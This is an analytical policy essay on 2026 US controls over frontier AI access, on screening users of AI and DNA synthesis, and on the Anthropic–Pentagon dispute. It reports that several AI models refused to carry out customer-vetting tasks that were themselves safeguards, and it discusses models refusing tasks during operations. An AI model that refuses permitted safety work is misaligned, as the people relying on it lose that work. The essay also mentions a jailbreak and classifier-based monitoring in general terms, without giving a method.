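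Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and its comparison covers only the tasks that Amazon's researchers tried. Someone who gets past the safeguards once might get further with a harder task. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

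Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and said that Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes security experts who wrote to object that the government had taken the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the government, noting that reports of what the models could do gave the government a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use them.

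That fear was reasonable for models this capable, and a short pause while government testers examined Amazon's report would have been easy to defend. But the public evidence about this jailbreak does not support a worldwide ban.

It gives even less support to sorting users by nationality, because a jailbreak works for anyone who learns it. If Anthropic had been able to follow the directive exactly, an extortionist in Florida could have kept using Fable while a hospital in Toronto lost it. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users didn't need a jailbreak. Separately, officials thought one of Anthropic's Mythos partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). That would be a reason to remove that one partner. Rozenshtein notes that barring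 all foreigners could even have locked out some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Anthropic's eventual fix was to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier applies regardless of nationality, so honest users everywhere have harmless requests blocked more often during ordinary coding.

### From nationality to a list

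On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, but Fable stayed offline. Semafor reported that the annex covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, and Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

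Access now depended on a person's employer. An Indian engineer at a listed bank could use Mythos 5, but an American engineer at an unlisted bank could not. This is a more sensible test than citizenship, because a bank can supervise its staff and answer for what they do. But outsiders couldn't tell why the government had chosen one bank over another. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced the front page of the letter but not the annex.

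Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again the next day. The company also announced four commitments to the government:

- It would give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It would report significant jailbreaks quickly, and share its research on attackers before publishing it.
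- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department demanded these four measures in exchange for lifting the controls. Anthropic presented them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, though Lutnick's second letter had mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. None of the measures involves checking users' nationality. Anthropic also said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access after the legal controls ended.

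### OpenAI's list of about 20

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released the model to a small group of partners instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked for this after seeing what the model could do. OpenAI had rated Sol below "critical" for hacking. In OpenAI's tests on the software behind two major web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own.

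*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, during the selection, OpenAI sent the government names and the government responded with feedback. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that about 20 organisations got access, that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it.

Nobody outside the process knows how companies were chosen for this list. Officials may have looked at each company's security or its importance to infrastructure, or they may have approved the companies they already knew. A hospital software supplier that was left out could not find out whether the government had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it. It would have known more if it had applied to OpenAI's own Daybreak programme, which at least has an application form and some stated factors.

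The preview was short, which limited the harm. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and Sol became generally available that month. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* casts doubt on whether the cooperation was voluntary. OpenAI was free to refuse, but the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline.

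### Who objected, and to what

The two companies and their critics mostly accepted that the government should have some say over dangerous models. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that Lutnick's letter met none of those standards. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the administration's speed, telling Semafor that officials had worked diligently for two weeks to protect both security and America's lead in AI.

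Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming one of its critics, had argued as soon as Trump signed the June 2 order that it really set up involuntary licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He called the directive "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it came from hostility to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, or from extreme caution about national security.

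Ball thinks the danger is real. As Mowshowitz summarizes his proposals, private auditors supervised by the government would check whether each AI company follows sound safety practices. The government would then regulate whole companies and would not need to approve each model. Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but expects that some limits on access to the very best models will still be necessary. Under Ball's plan, someone would still have to decide who gets a model like Mythos, and a company with sound safety practices could make that decision badly.

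Foreign governments had no say in these decisions. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, cited the shutdown before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology. European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI under their own countries' control. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary for IAPP, disagrees with those who saw the shutdown as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or other allies. The shutdown hit Americans just as hard, which supports his view. But American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the lack of intent does not make a hospital in Lyon that depends on the model any safer.

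### The unpublished framework

In early August, the administration finished the framework that Trump's order required, but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on September 10. On October 13, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed some of what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House still does not appear to have published the framework, criteria for choosing trusted partners, or a way to appeal.

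Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a developer that knew the details of the hacking test could train its model to score just below the threshold. But that argument doesn't apply to the rules for choosing recipients. BIS publishes the grounds for putting a company on the Entity List while keeping its intelligence about each company secret, and the White House could do the same for trusted partners.

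Members of Congress began asking questions within a week of the directive. A letter of June 18, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), called it a significant new use of export controls and raised its implications for other AI companies. Several senators later asked for details of the framework. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the Commerce Department's claim to control the use of models. Lawmakers have also drafted bills on frontier models themselves:

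- The *Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, is very close to Ball's auditing plan, in his own view.
- The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Representative Nate Moran, uses a model's capabilities to decide which models it covers.
- The *Frontier Act* and the *AI Kill Switch Act* are, according to the Center for American Progress, early attempts to set rules for frontier models and for restricting them.

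The Center also wants the government to disclose any restriction it places on a model and courts to be able to review the restriction. None of these bills appears to have become law. Until Congress or a court decides whether using a model is an export, the Commerce Department could send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

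## Can screening establish what a recipient intends to do?

Screening can't establish what a recipient intends to do, because nobody can observe an intention. A provider can only gather evidence of how likely a harmful plan is, and that evidence goes out of date. A penetration tester may truthfully say in January that she wants access to protect her clients, then lose her job in June and start selling the vulnerabilities she finds.

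An organisation's plans can also differ from those of the people who work there. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, points out that a malicious person may work inside a legitimate institution. If, hypothetically, one person in 5,000 would misuse a model, a provider that approved 1,000 honest organisations with 75 users each (the limit for Anthropic's Red Team Access) would approve about 15 people who would misuse it.

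### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The best evidence is hard to fake and bears closely on what the recipient will do with the capability. This table runs roughly from the weakest kind to the strongest:

| Evidence | How hard to fake | How closely it bears on use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement of purpose | Very easy | Closely, if true | Anyone willing to lie |
| Signed attestation with liability | Easy, but costly if discovered | Closely, if true | People with no assets, or beyond the reach of a court |
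| Institution's mission | Fairly hard for a well-known institution | Loosely | Staff with plans of their own |
| Credentials and past work | Hard, since they take years to build | Loosely, because they show ability and past conduct | A change of mind |
| Permission to test a named system | Hard, if the provider confirms it with the owner | Closely, for that system | What the tester does with the findings |
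| Technical limits on the task | Hard to get around, if well built | They restrict use whatever the purpose | Harm that is possible within the limits |
| Observed use | Hard to hide on the provider's own machines | Directly | Anything that happens elsewhere |

A bare statement of intended use is worth collecting, even though anyone can make one up, because the provider can compare it with later use, as banks compare a customer's activity with their profile. If a firm says it will analyse malware and then spends a week writing exploits for power-station controllers, the provider has a reason to contact it. With an attestation, a false answer is itself a breach of contract, so the provider can cut the customer off for lying without having to prove that anyone came to harm.

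How far a piece of evidence should reassure a provider depends on how much more often honest applicants can produce it than malicious ones:

*Odds of malice after seeing the evidence = odds before × (share of malicious applicants who have it ÷ share of honest applicants who have it).*

Suppose again that one applicant in 5,000 is malicious, and that 80% of honest applicants and 40% of malicious ones hold a hacking certificate. Seeing the certificate halves the odds of malice, to about one in 10,000. The certificate takes months to earn but adds little, because attackers need the same skills as testers. Now suppose that 80% of honest applicants but only 5% of malicious ones can get a bank's permission to test its systems. Confirming that permission cuts the odds by a factor of 16, to about one in 80,000. These percentages are invented, but a provider deciding what evidence to request should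 consider what share of malicious applicants could supply it. This is easy to forget because nearly all applicants are honest.

Without trusting the applicant's paperwork, a provider can check whether a system's owner has given permission to test it. The provider could find the owner's phone number independently and call, or ask the owner to place a code on the system's website, as web companies do to check who controls a domain. This distinguishes a hospital's security team from a thief with a copy of its patient-records program, because the thief can't get the hospital's permission. But other hospitals may run the same program, so a tester with permission from one can learn how to break into all of them.

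Technical limits on access make a recipient's intentions matter less, but they don't help establish what those intentions are. For example, Anthropic lets businesses use Mythos to scan their code but doesn't let them prompt it.

### How many people a good check gets wrong

Malicious applicants are rare, so even an accurate check refuses mostly honest people. For illustration, if 20 of 100,000 applicants are malicious, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else will refuse 18 malicious applicants and 4,999 honest ones, and admit 2 malicious ones. About one in 280 of the applicants it refuses is malicious.

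The provider then reviews everyone it refused. The reviewers clear 95% of the honest applicants and, by mistake, 10% of the malicious ones. Rounded to whole people, the totals become:

| | After the check | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants refused | 4,999 | 250 |
| Malicious applicants refused | 18 | 16 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 2 | 4 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 0.4% | 6% |

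The review admits about 4,750 honest people who would otherwise be refused, along with about two more malicious ones. That tradeoff seems good for help with testing software, but worse for a model that could help someone spread a virus, where the harm is harder to undo. The provider has to decide how many honest applicants it is willing to turn away in order to keep out one more malicious one, and the number should differ between the two fields.

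The example also favours the check by assuming that everyone applies only once. Anthropic's cyber programme lets a refused applicant try again after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a malicious applicant would have a 65% chance of getting in within ten attempts. The attempts wouldn't really be independent. The provider would have his earlier applications on file, which would lower his chances, but he would also have learned something from each refusal, which would raise them.

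Nobody can fully measure the error rates of screening. A provider can estimate how often it wrongly refuses applicants by reviewing a sample of refusals, but a malicious applicant who passes looks like any other customer until he does something the provider notices.

### DNA suppliers have the same problem

The closest tested parallel is the sale of synthetic DNA. A customer uploads a genetic sequence, and the supplier makes and ships the DNA. A researcher may need part of a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, while someone else may want the same part to rebuild the virus. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* notes that an order shows the supplier both what the customer wants and who the customer is. An AI company has similar information when a verified user sends a request.

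Suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen customers check a customer's identity when she opens an account and compare each order with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If they find a match, they ask about the user and her purpose. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules from 2024: official guidance from the US and from the UK, an international standard, and the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Under all four, suppliers should verify that someone ordering a sequence of concern is a legitimate customer with a legitimate use for it. The rules differ on details. For instance, only the British guidance and the industry protocol mention government-issued ID for these orders.

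Suppose a vaccine start-up orders a DNA sequence that the supplier's software flags. Carter and colleagues describe forms from IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit, under which the supplier first confirms who the buyer is, perhaps by video call or through an identity service. It checks that her email and shipping address match the company. It looks for publications, grants or licences that fit the organism, then asks what the DNA is for.

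The question about intended use works worst. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often just write "research purposes". Even a full answer may not help much, because few people can judge it. At one workshop, a participant with a PhD in biomedical engineering tried to assess a list of flagged sequences from several unrelated organisms, and came away with new respect for professional screeners. An expert on one pathogen may know little about the legitimate uses of another.

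The forms therefore rely on someone closer to the work. If a biosafety officer at the customer's institution has reviewed the project and signs the form, the supplier doesn't have to judge the purpose itself. An early draft asked for this signature from every established life-science institution. IBBIS then learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including some that the Institut Pasteur funds, have no formal approval process. Customers without such a process can now offer other evidence, such as proof that the institution is an established legal entity or that it provides biosafety training. These facts about the institution are easier to check than a purpose, but the supplier can learn little from them about the particular order.

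The supplier's customer may not be the person who will use the DNA. Some are resellers, who send orders abroad and deliver the product to laboratories in their own country. The forms include an attestation by resellers that they will screen their own customers, but this works only if a reseller admits to being one.

### How well suppliers do it

Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, measured how accurately people and AI models can research a customer. The screeners checked where each customer worked, whether the institution did life-science research, whether the email address belonged to it, and whether the customer or institution appeared on a sanctions list. They also searched for the customer's relevant past work. On 41 customer profiles, two human experts raised or withheld flags correctly 89.0% of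 the time. The best AI system scored 90.2%, which is no real difference in a sample this small. The human check cost about $14 per customer, and the AI check, including a person to review its report, cost $1.18. At those prices, researching the 5,017 people refused in the example above would cost about $70,000 by hand or $6,000 with AI.

That makes a second check cheap enough that providers of expensive services, at least, have little reason to skip it because of cost. But the profiles described real, honest researchers, so the scores don't show how well the screeners would detect someone who was lying. Acelas and colleagues ran one small test with an invented customer. All ten AI configurations noticed most of the warning signs, but eight still accepted the customer's invented institution as genuine. The models date from before November 2025, and newer ones may do better. Several other models,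 including OpenAI's GPT-5, could not be tested because they kept refusing to vet the customers, citing biosecurity concerns, even though the vetting was itself a safeguard.

Some errors depend on where the customer lives. Carter and colleagues heard from suppliers that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses even when they work at well-established universities. Reviewers who treat a personal address as suspicious will refuse more of these researchers, but ignoring it means losing a warning sign that is useful elsewhere. Acelas and colleagues warn that their data overstate the accuracy for students, technicians and secretive start-ups, because the test included only customers with a public record.

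Companies' screening practices vary a good deal. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 organisations in late 2023, mostly suppliers and nearly all members of the industry consortium. No two seemed to screen in exactly the same way. Only seven regularly or randomly evaluated their own procedures, and some of the others thought automation made this unnecessary. Very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious customer to the police, which Kane and Parker considered perhaps the most pressing weakness. The 38 organisations that didn't take part may well do less.

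Test purchases have produced worse results. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that 36 of 38 companies in one exercise supplied what the testers ordered. This is strong evidence that dangerous orders can get through, but weaker evidence about customer screening, because a customer check should clear a tester who is a genuine researcher. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium plans a better test, described in *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, that would send suppliers orders pairing particular sequences with particular customer profiles. If a supplier treats the same sequence differently when the customer's story makes no sense, its customer check has some effect.

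The 2010 US guidance gives refused customers no right of appeal. Officials considered suggestions to add one but rejected them because suppliers already reserve the right to refuse orders for many reasons, though this reasoning does not help honest researchers who can't get their material.

### The rules for DNA suppliers

Most of this screening has been voluntary. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls it "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, and complains that suppliers who skip the checks can take orders away from those who do them. In July 2026, Acelas and colleagues found that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers.

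On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy that moved the United States closer to requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (DNA letters) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get around their checks, so the government will no longer rely mainly on suppliers' own claims that they comply. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

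A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against her whole institution. This gives universities a reason to watch their staff, much as OpenAI's indemnity gives companies that use Daybreak a reason to watch theirs. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House would extend the requirements. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill in February.

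Britain has issued guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to assess whether a customer has a legitimate need, using checks modelled on the ones banks use. The act was still a draft in July 2026. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects US rules to spread in practice because foreign suppliers want to sell to American buyers.

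Outsiders may never learn exactly how well individual suppliers perform. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of them to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't tell which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty is sensible, but it makes it harder for honest customers to find out whether a supplier treats them fairly.

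### Checking while the recipient works

The provider of a hosted model can monitor how it is used, whereas a DNA supplier cannot observe its product after shipping it. For each request, the provider can log the account, the time, the text, the model's answer and any tools the model used. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in use, and found that commercial products already contain the technology needed for 15 of them.

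Logs are of little use unless something directs reviewers to the relevant entries. A request for working attack code is a reasonable trigger for an alert when it comes from an ordinary user, but approved penetration testers make such requests routinely, and a provider that investigated every one would soon stop reading the alerts. False alarms have also been a serious burden for DNA suppliers. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many of those who commented on the US guidance named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening.

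A provider can get more useful alerts by approving a task instead of a customer. Suppose a security testing firm has a contract to test a bank in the first two weeks of March. The approval could name the bank's network addresses, the permitted techniques and the end date. The provider could then investigate commands aimed at any other address, or work that continues past the end date. It could also enforce some of these terms technically, for example by blocking the model's tools from connecting to unlisted addresses.

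Task-level approval suits agents that act on live systems. It works much less well when a tester pastes in code and asks for flaws, since the provider may not be able to tell whose code it is. It is also slower. A firm that starts two contracts a week would need to request about 100 approvals a year, and a client whose network is under attack can't wait for approval. A provider could approve routine tasks automatically once the client has confirmed them, and have its reviewers check only unusual targets.

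When an approval expires, the provider can update its evidence by asking again who owns the company, which staff still work there and whether their accreditations are current. It can also compare a year of use with the purpose on the original form, which is much better evidence than a second statement of purpose. Someone who has privately changed her plans will still pass unless her use has also changed.

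A provider also has to decide how long to keep the logs. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, while the new US policy requires DNA suppliers to keep their records for at least eight years. The eight-year period dates from the industry's 2009 protocol and the 2010 guidance, which based it on the time limit for prosecuting people who possess biological agents without a peaceful justification. Thirty days is enough to investigate an alert, but if a victim discovers an attack six months later, the log that would have identified the attacker will no longer exist.

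The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a public letter in June 2026 calling for DNA suppliers to be required to screen orders and keep long-term records (listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The letter, which appears in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), argues that records let investigators trace a threat that passed the first check, including one made up of orders that looked harmless individually, and that people who know they can be traced are less likely to attempt harm. Both arguments apply to AI models, but a DNA record contains a sequence and an address, while eight years of a company's prompts could contain most of what the company knows.

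A refusal alone sends a malicious customer to the next supplier, so Joshua and colleagues regard reports to law enforcement as an increasingly crucial complement to refusals. Under the new US policy, screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. However, reporting makes false refusals more serious. If the provider in the earlier example reported everyone its first check refused, the police would receive 5,017 names, of which 18 were worth reporting. If it waited for the review, they would receive 266 names, of which 16 were worth reporting. A provider should therefore finish its review before it reports anyone, unless it sees signs of an attack under way.

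### When the customer's work is confidential

Customers often have good reasons not to want a provider to read their work. A DNA sequence can be a drug company's most valuable secret, and suppliers generally promise in their contracts not to share a customer's identity or sequences with third parties, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. With AI models, a leak can also harm people other than the customer. The log of a bank's penetration test lists ways in that the bank hasn't yet closed, so anyone who steals the provider's logs could attack many of the provider's customers. A hospital's prompts may include patients' records.

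Some screening systems can check a customer's work without reading it. SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT, breaks each DNA order into fragments, encrypts them, and compares the encrypted fragments with an encrypted database of dangerous sequences. Customers keep their designs secret, and nobody can search the database for sequences to misuse. This works because the system only has to look for matches with known sequences. An AI company can't list every harmful request, so its classifiers normally have to read the text.

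Another option is to leave the details with the customer's institution. SecureDNA is piloting certificates that link a biosafety officer's approval to the screening system, so that a researcher can order the sequences her certificate covers. The university keeps the file on her project, and the supplier sees only that a responsible person has approved it. The supplier has to trust the officer, whose signature it already relied on.

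An AI company could let customers hold their own logs in a similar way:

1. A classifier reads each request on the provider's machines, and the provider then deletes the text unless the classifier raises an alert.
2. The customer stores the complete log and agrees to keep it for, say, two years.
3. The provider keeps a *hash* of each entry, a short string computed from the text. Changing even one letter of the entry would produce a different hash.
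4. After an alert or a police inquiry, the customer shows the relevant entries to the provider or an independent auditor, who recomputes the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered them.

The provider would no longer hold other people's confidential information, and the customer could not alter the log undetected. The customer could still destroy it. The hashes would show that entries were missing, and the contract could treat that as grounds for ending access, but nobody could recover the contents. The provider would also be unable to search old requests for a kind of misuse that its classifier had not been designed to detect. The arrangement would be reasonable for a large bank, which would have to answer for missing records, but poor for a new and unknown company.

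Monitoring is harder still when the model runs on the customer's own equipment. Ansari finds that current mechanisms work only if whoever operates the model cooperates. DNA suppliers face a similar problem with *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. The new US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A model on a customer's servers could require authorisation in the same way, but a customer who controls the hardware has more opportunity to tamper with it. Joshua and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

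### What a provider can verify

A provider can often verify what a recipient is authorised to do and what it does, but can infer the recipient's purpose only from those. In the hospital example, the provider can confirm with the hospital that the security team has permission to test the patient-records program, and can check its own logs to see that the team examined only that program. It may also see the team use the model to write a patch, or find that the software's maker has published a fix. A patch is about the best possible evidence of a defensive purpose, but the provider sees it only after granting access.

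## What changes when the recipient is a government?

A hospital can confirm that it authorised its security team's work, but an army approves its own work and may run the model on classified networks that the AI company can't see.

Most other checks are less useful too when the customer is a government. Verifying its identity tells the provider nothing new, because nobody doubts who it is. An attestation that all use will be lawful is weaker when the customer's own lawyers decide what the law allows. A provider would normally report a suspected crime to the authorities, but here it suspects the authorities themselves. The customer can also retaliate by cancelling contracts, withholding licences or forbidding other companies to deal with the provider. In 2026 the US Department of War (the Department of Defense until September 2025) took some of these steps against Anthropic.

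### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

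In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other companies through the department's new AI strategy, which required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026).

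The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, reportedly with help from Claude. An Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about the model's role. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

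On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

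On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, so a firm that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

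### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military technology purchases | A 2018 law on federal technology purchases |
| Who can pose a "supply chain risk" | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
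| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and the wider bans | The department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from the memo's suggestion of a back door. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter Claude or shut it down once the department had installed it. Lin also thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating or discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model.

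In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered the next version of Claude, since the department needs new models and Anthropic decides how to train them. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks can qualify, even for a good reason. The department had kept seeking a deal through years of Anthropic's public advocacy, which the majority took as evidence against retaliation.

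The majority has a point about future versions, but its reading of the law covers much ordinary software. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that a company able to suspend a subscription for non-payment could also "deny" the government its product. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the law to deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Lin's account of the motive fits the documents better, because a refused contract term explains why the department would change supplier but not why its risk assessment discussed press coverage.

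On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

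The ban covers the department's own work but not the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description of the terms is much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it kept.

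### The case for each side

Unlike a software company, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, observes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions the jet could fly. Lawfare reported that Michael called Anthropic's position undemocratic because it added a company's policies to the laws Congress had passed.

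The department also worries that a model could refuse a task during an operation. Suppose a missile-defence crew uses Claude to sort radar tracks. During a mass attack, the crew hands more of the work to the model, which refuses because the task now looks like autonomous warfare. The crew would have no time to phone Anthropic for an exception, which is what Michael says the company's leaders proposed at a meeting in December 2025. The department tests each version before using it, but tests can miss refusals that happen only in rare conditions. Hegseth's strategy also calls for the department to have new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to look for such refusals.

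Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons because today's models make mistakes that a trained soldier would not. The company that builds a model should know a good deal about how it fails. Amodei accepts that such weapons may one day be vital to national defence, and he offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

He argues that surveillance law is out of date. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine them for millions of people. A capable model could do it automatically. An agency could therefore keep a promise to obey the law and still do much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

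The surveillance argument seems the stronger of the two, because the department can test a weapon's reliability for itself, but testing can't fix a gap in the law. None of these arguments required a fight, because the department could have bought from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. If officials distrusted Claude, they also had some reason to keep it out of contractors' weapons software. They had no comparable reason to stop the boot seller from using it, and even the ruling that the government won does not allow them to do that.

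### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, and a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

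The contract protects these lines mostly by referring to existing rules. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After public criticism, the two sides added a clause on March 2 that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially purchased personal data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement.

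The surveillance clause covers the commercial data that worried Amodei, although the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. The weapons clause is weaker, because the department writes its own policy and could stop requiring human control. On a podcast in March, Lawfare's Alan Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might be relying in good faith on guidelines that the Pentagon felt free to change. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the rules as they stood when the parties signed. The published text gives a date for the main directive on autonomous weapons but not for "Department policy."

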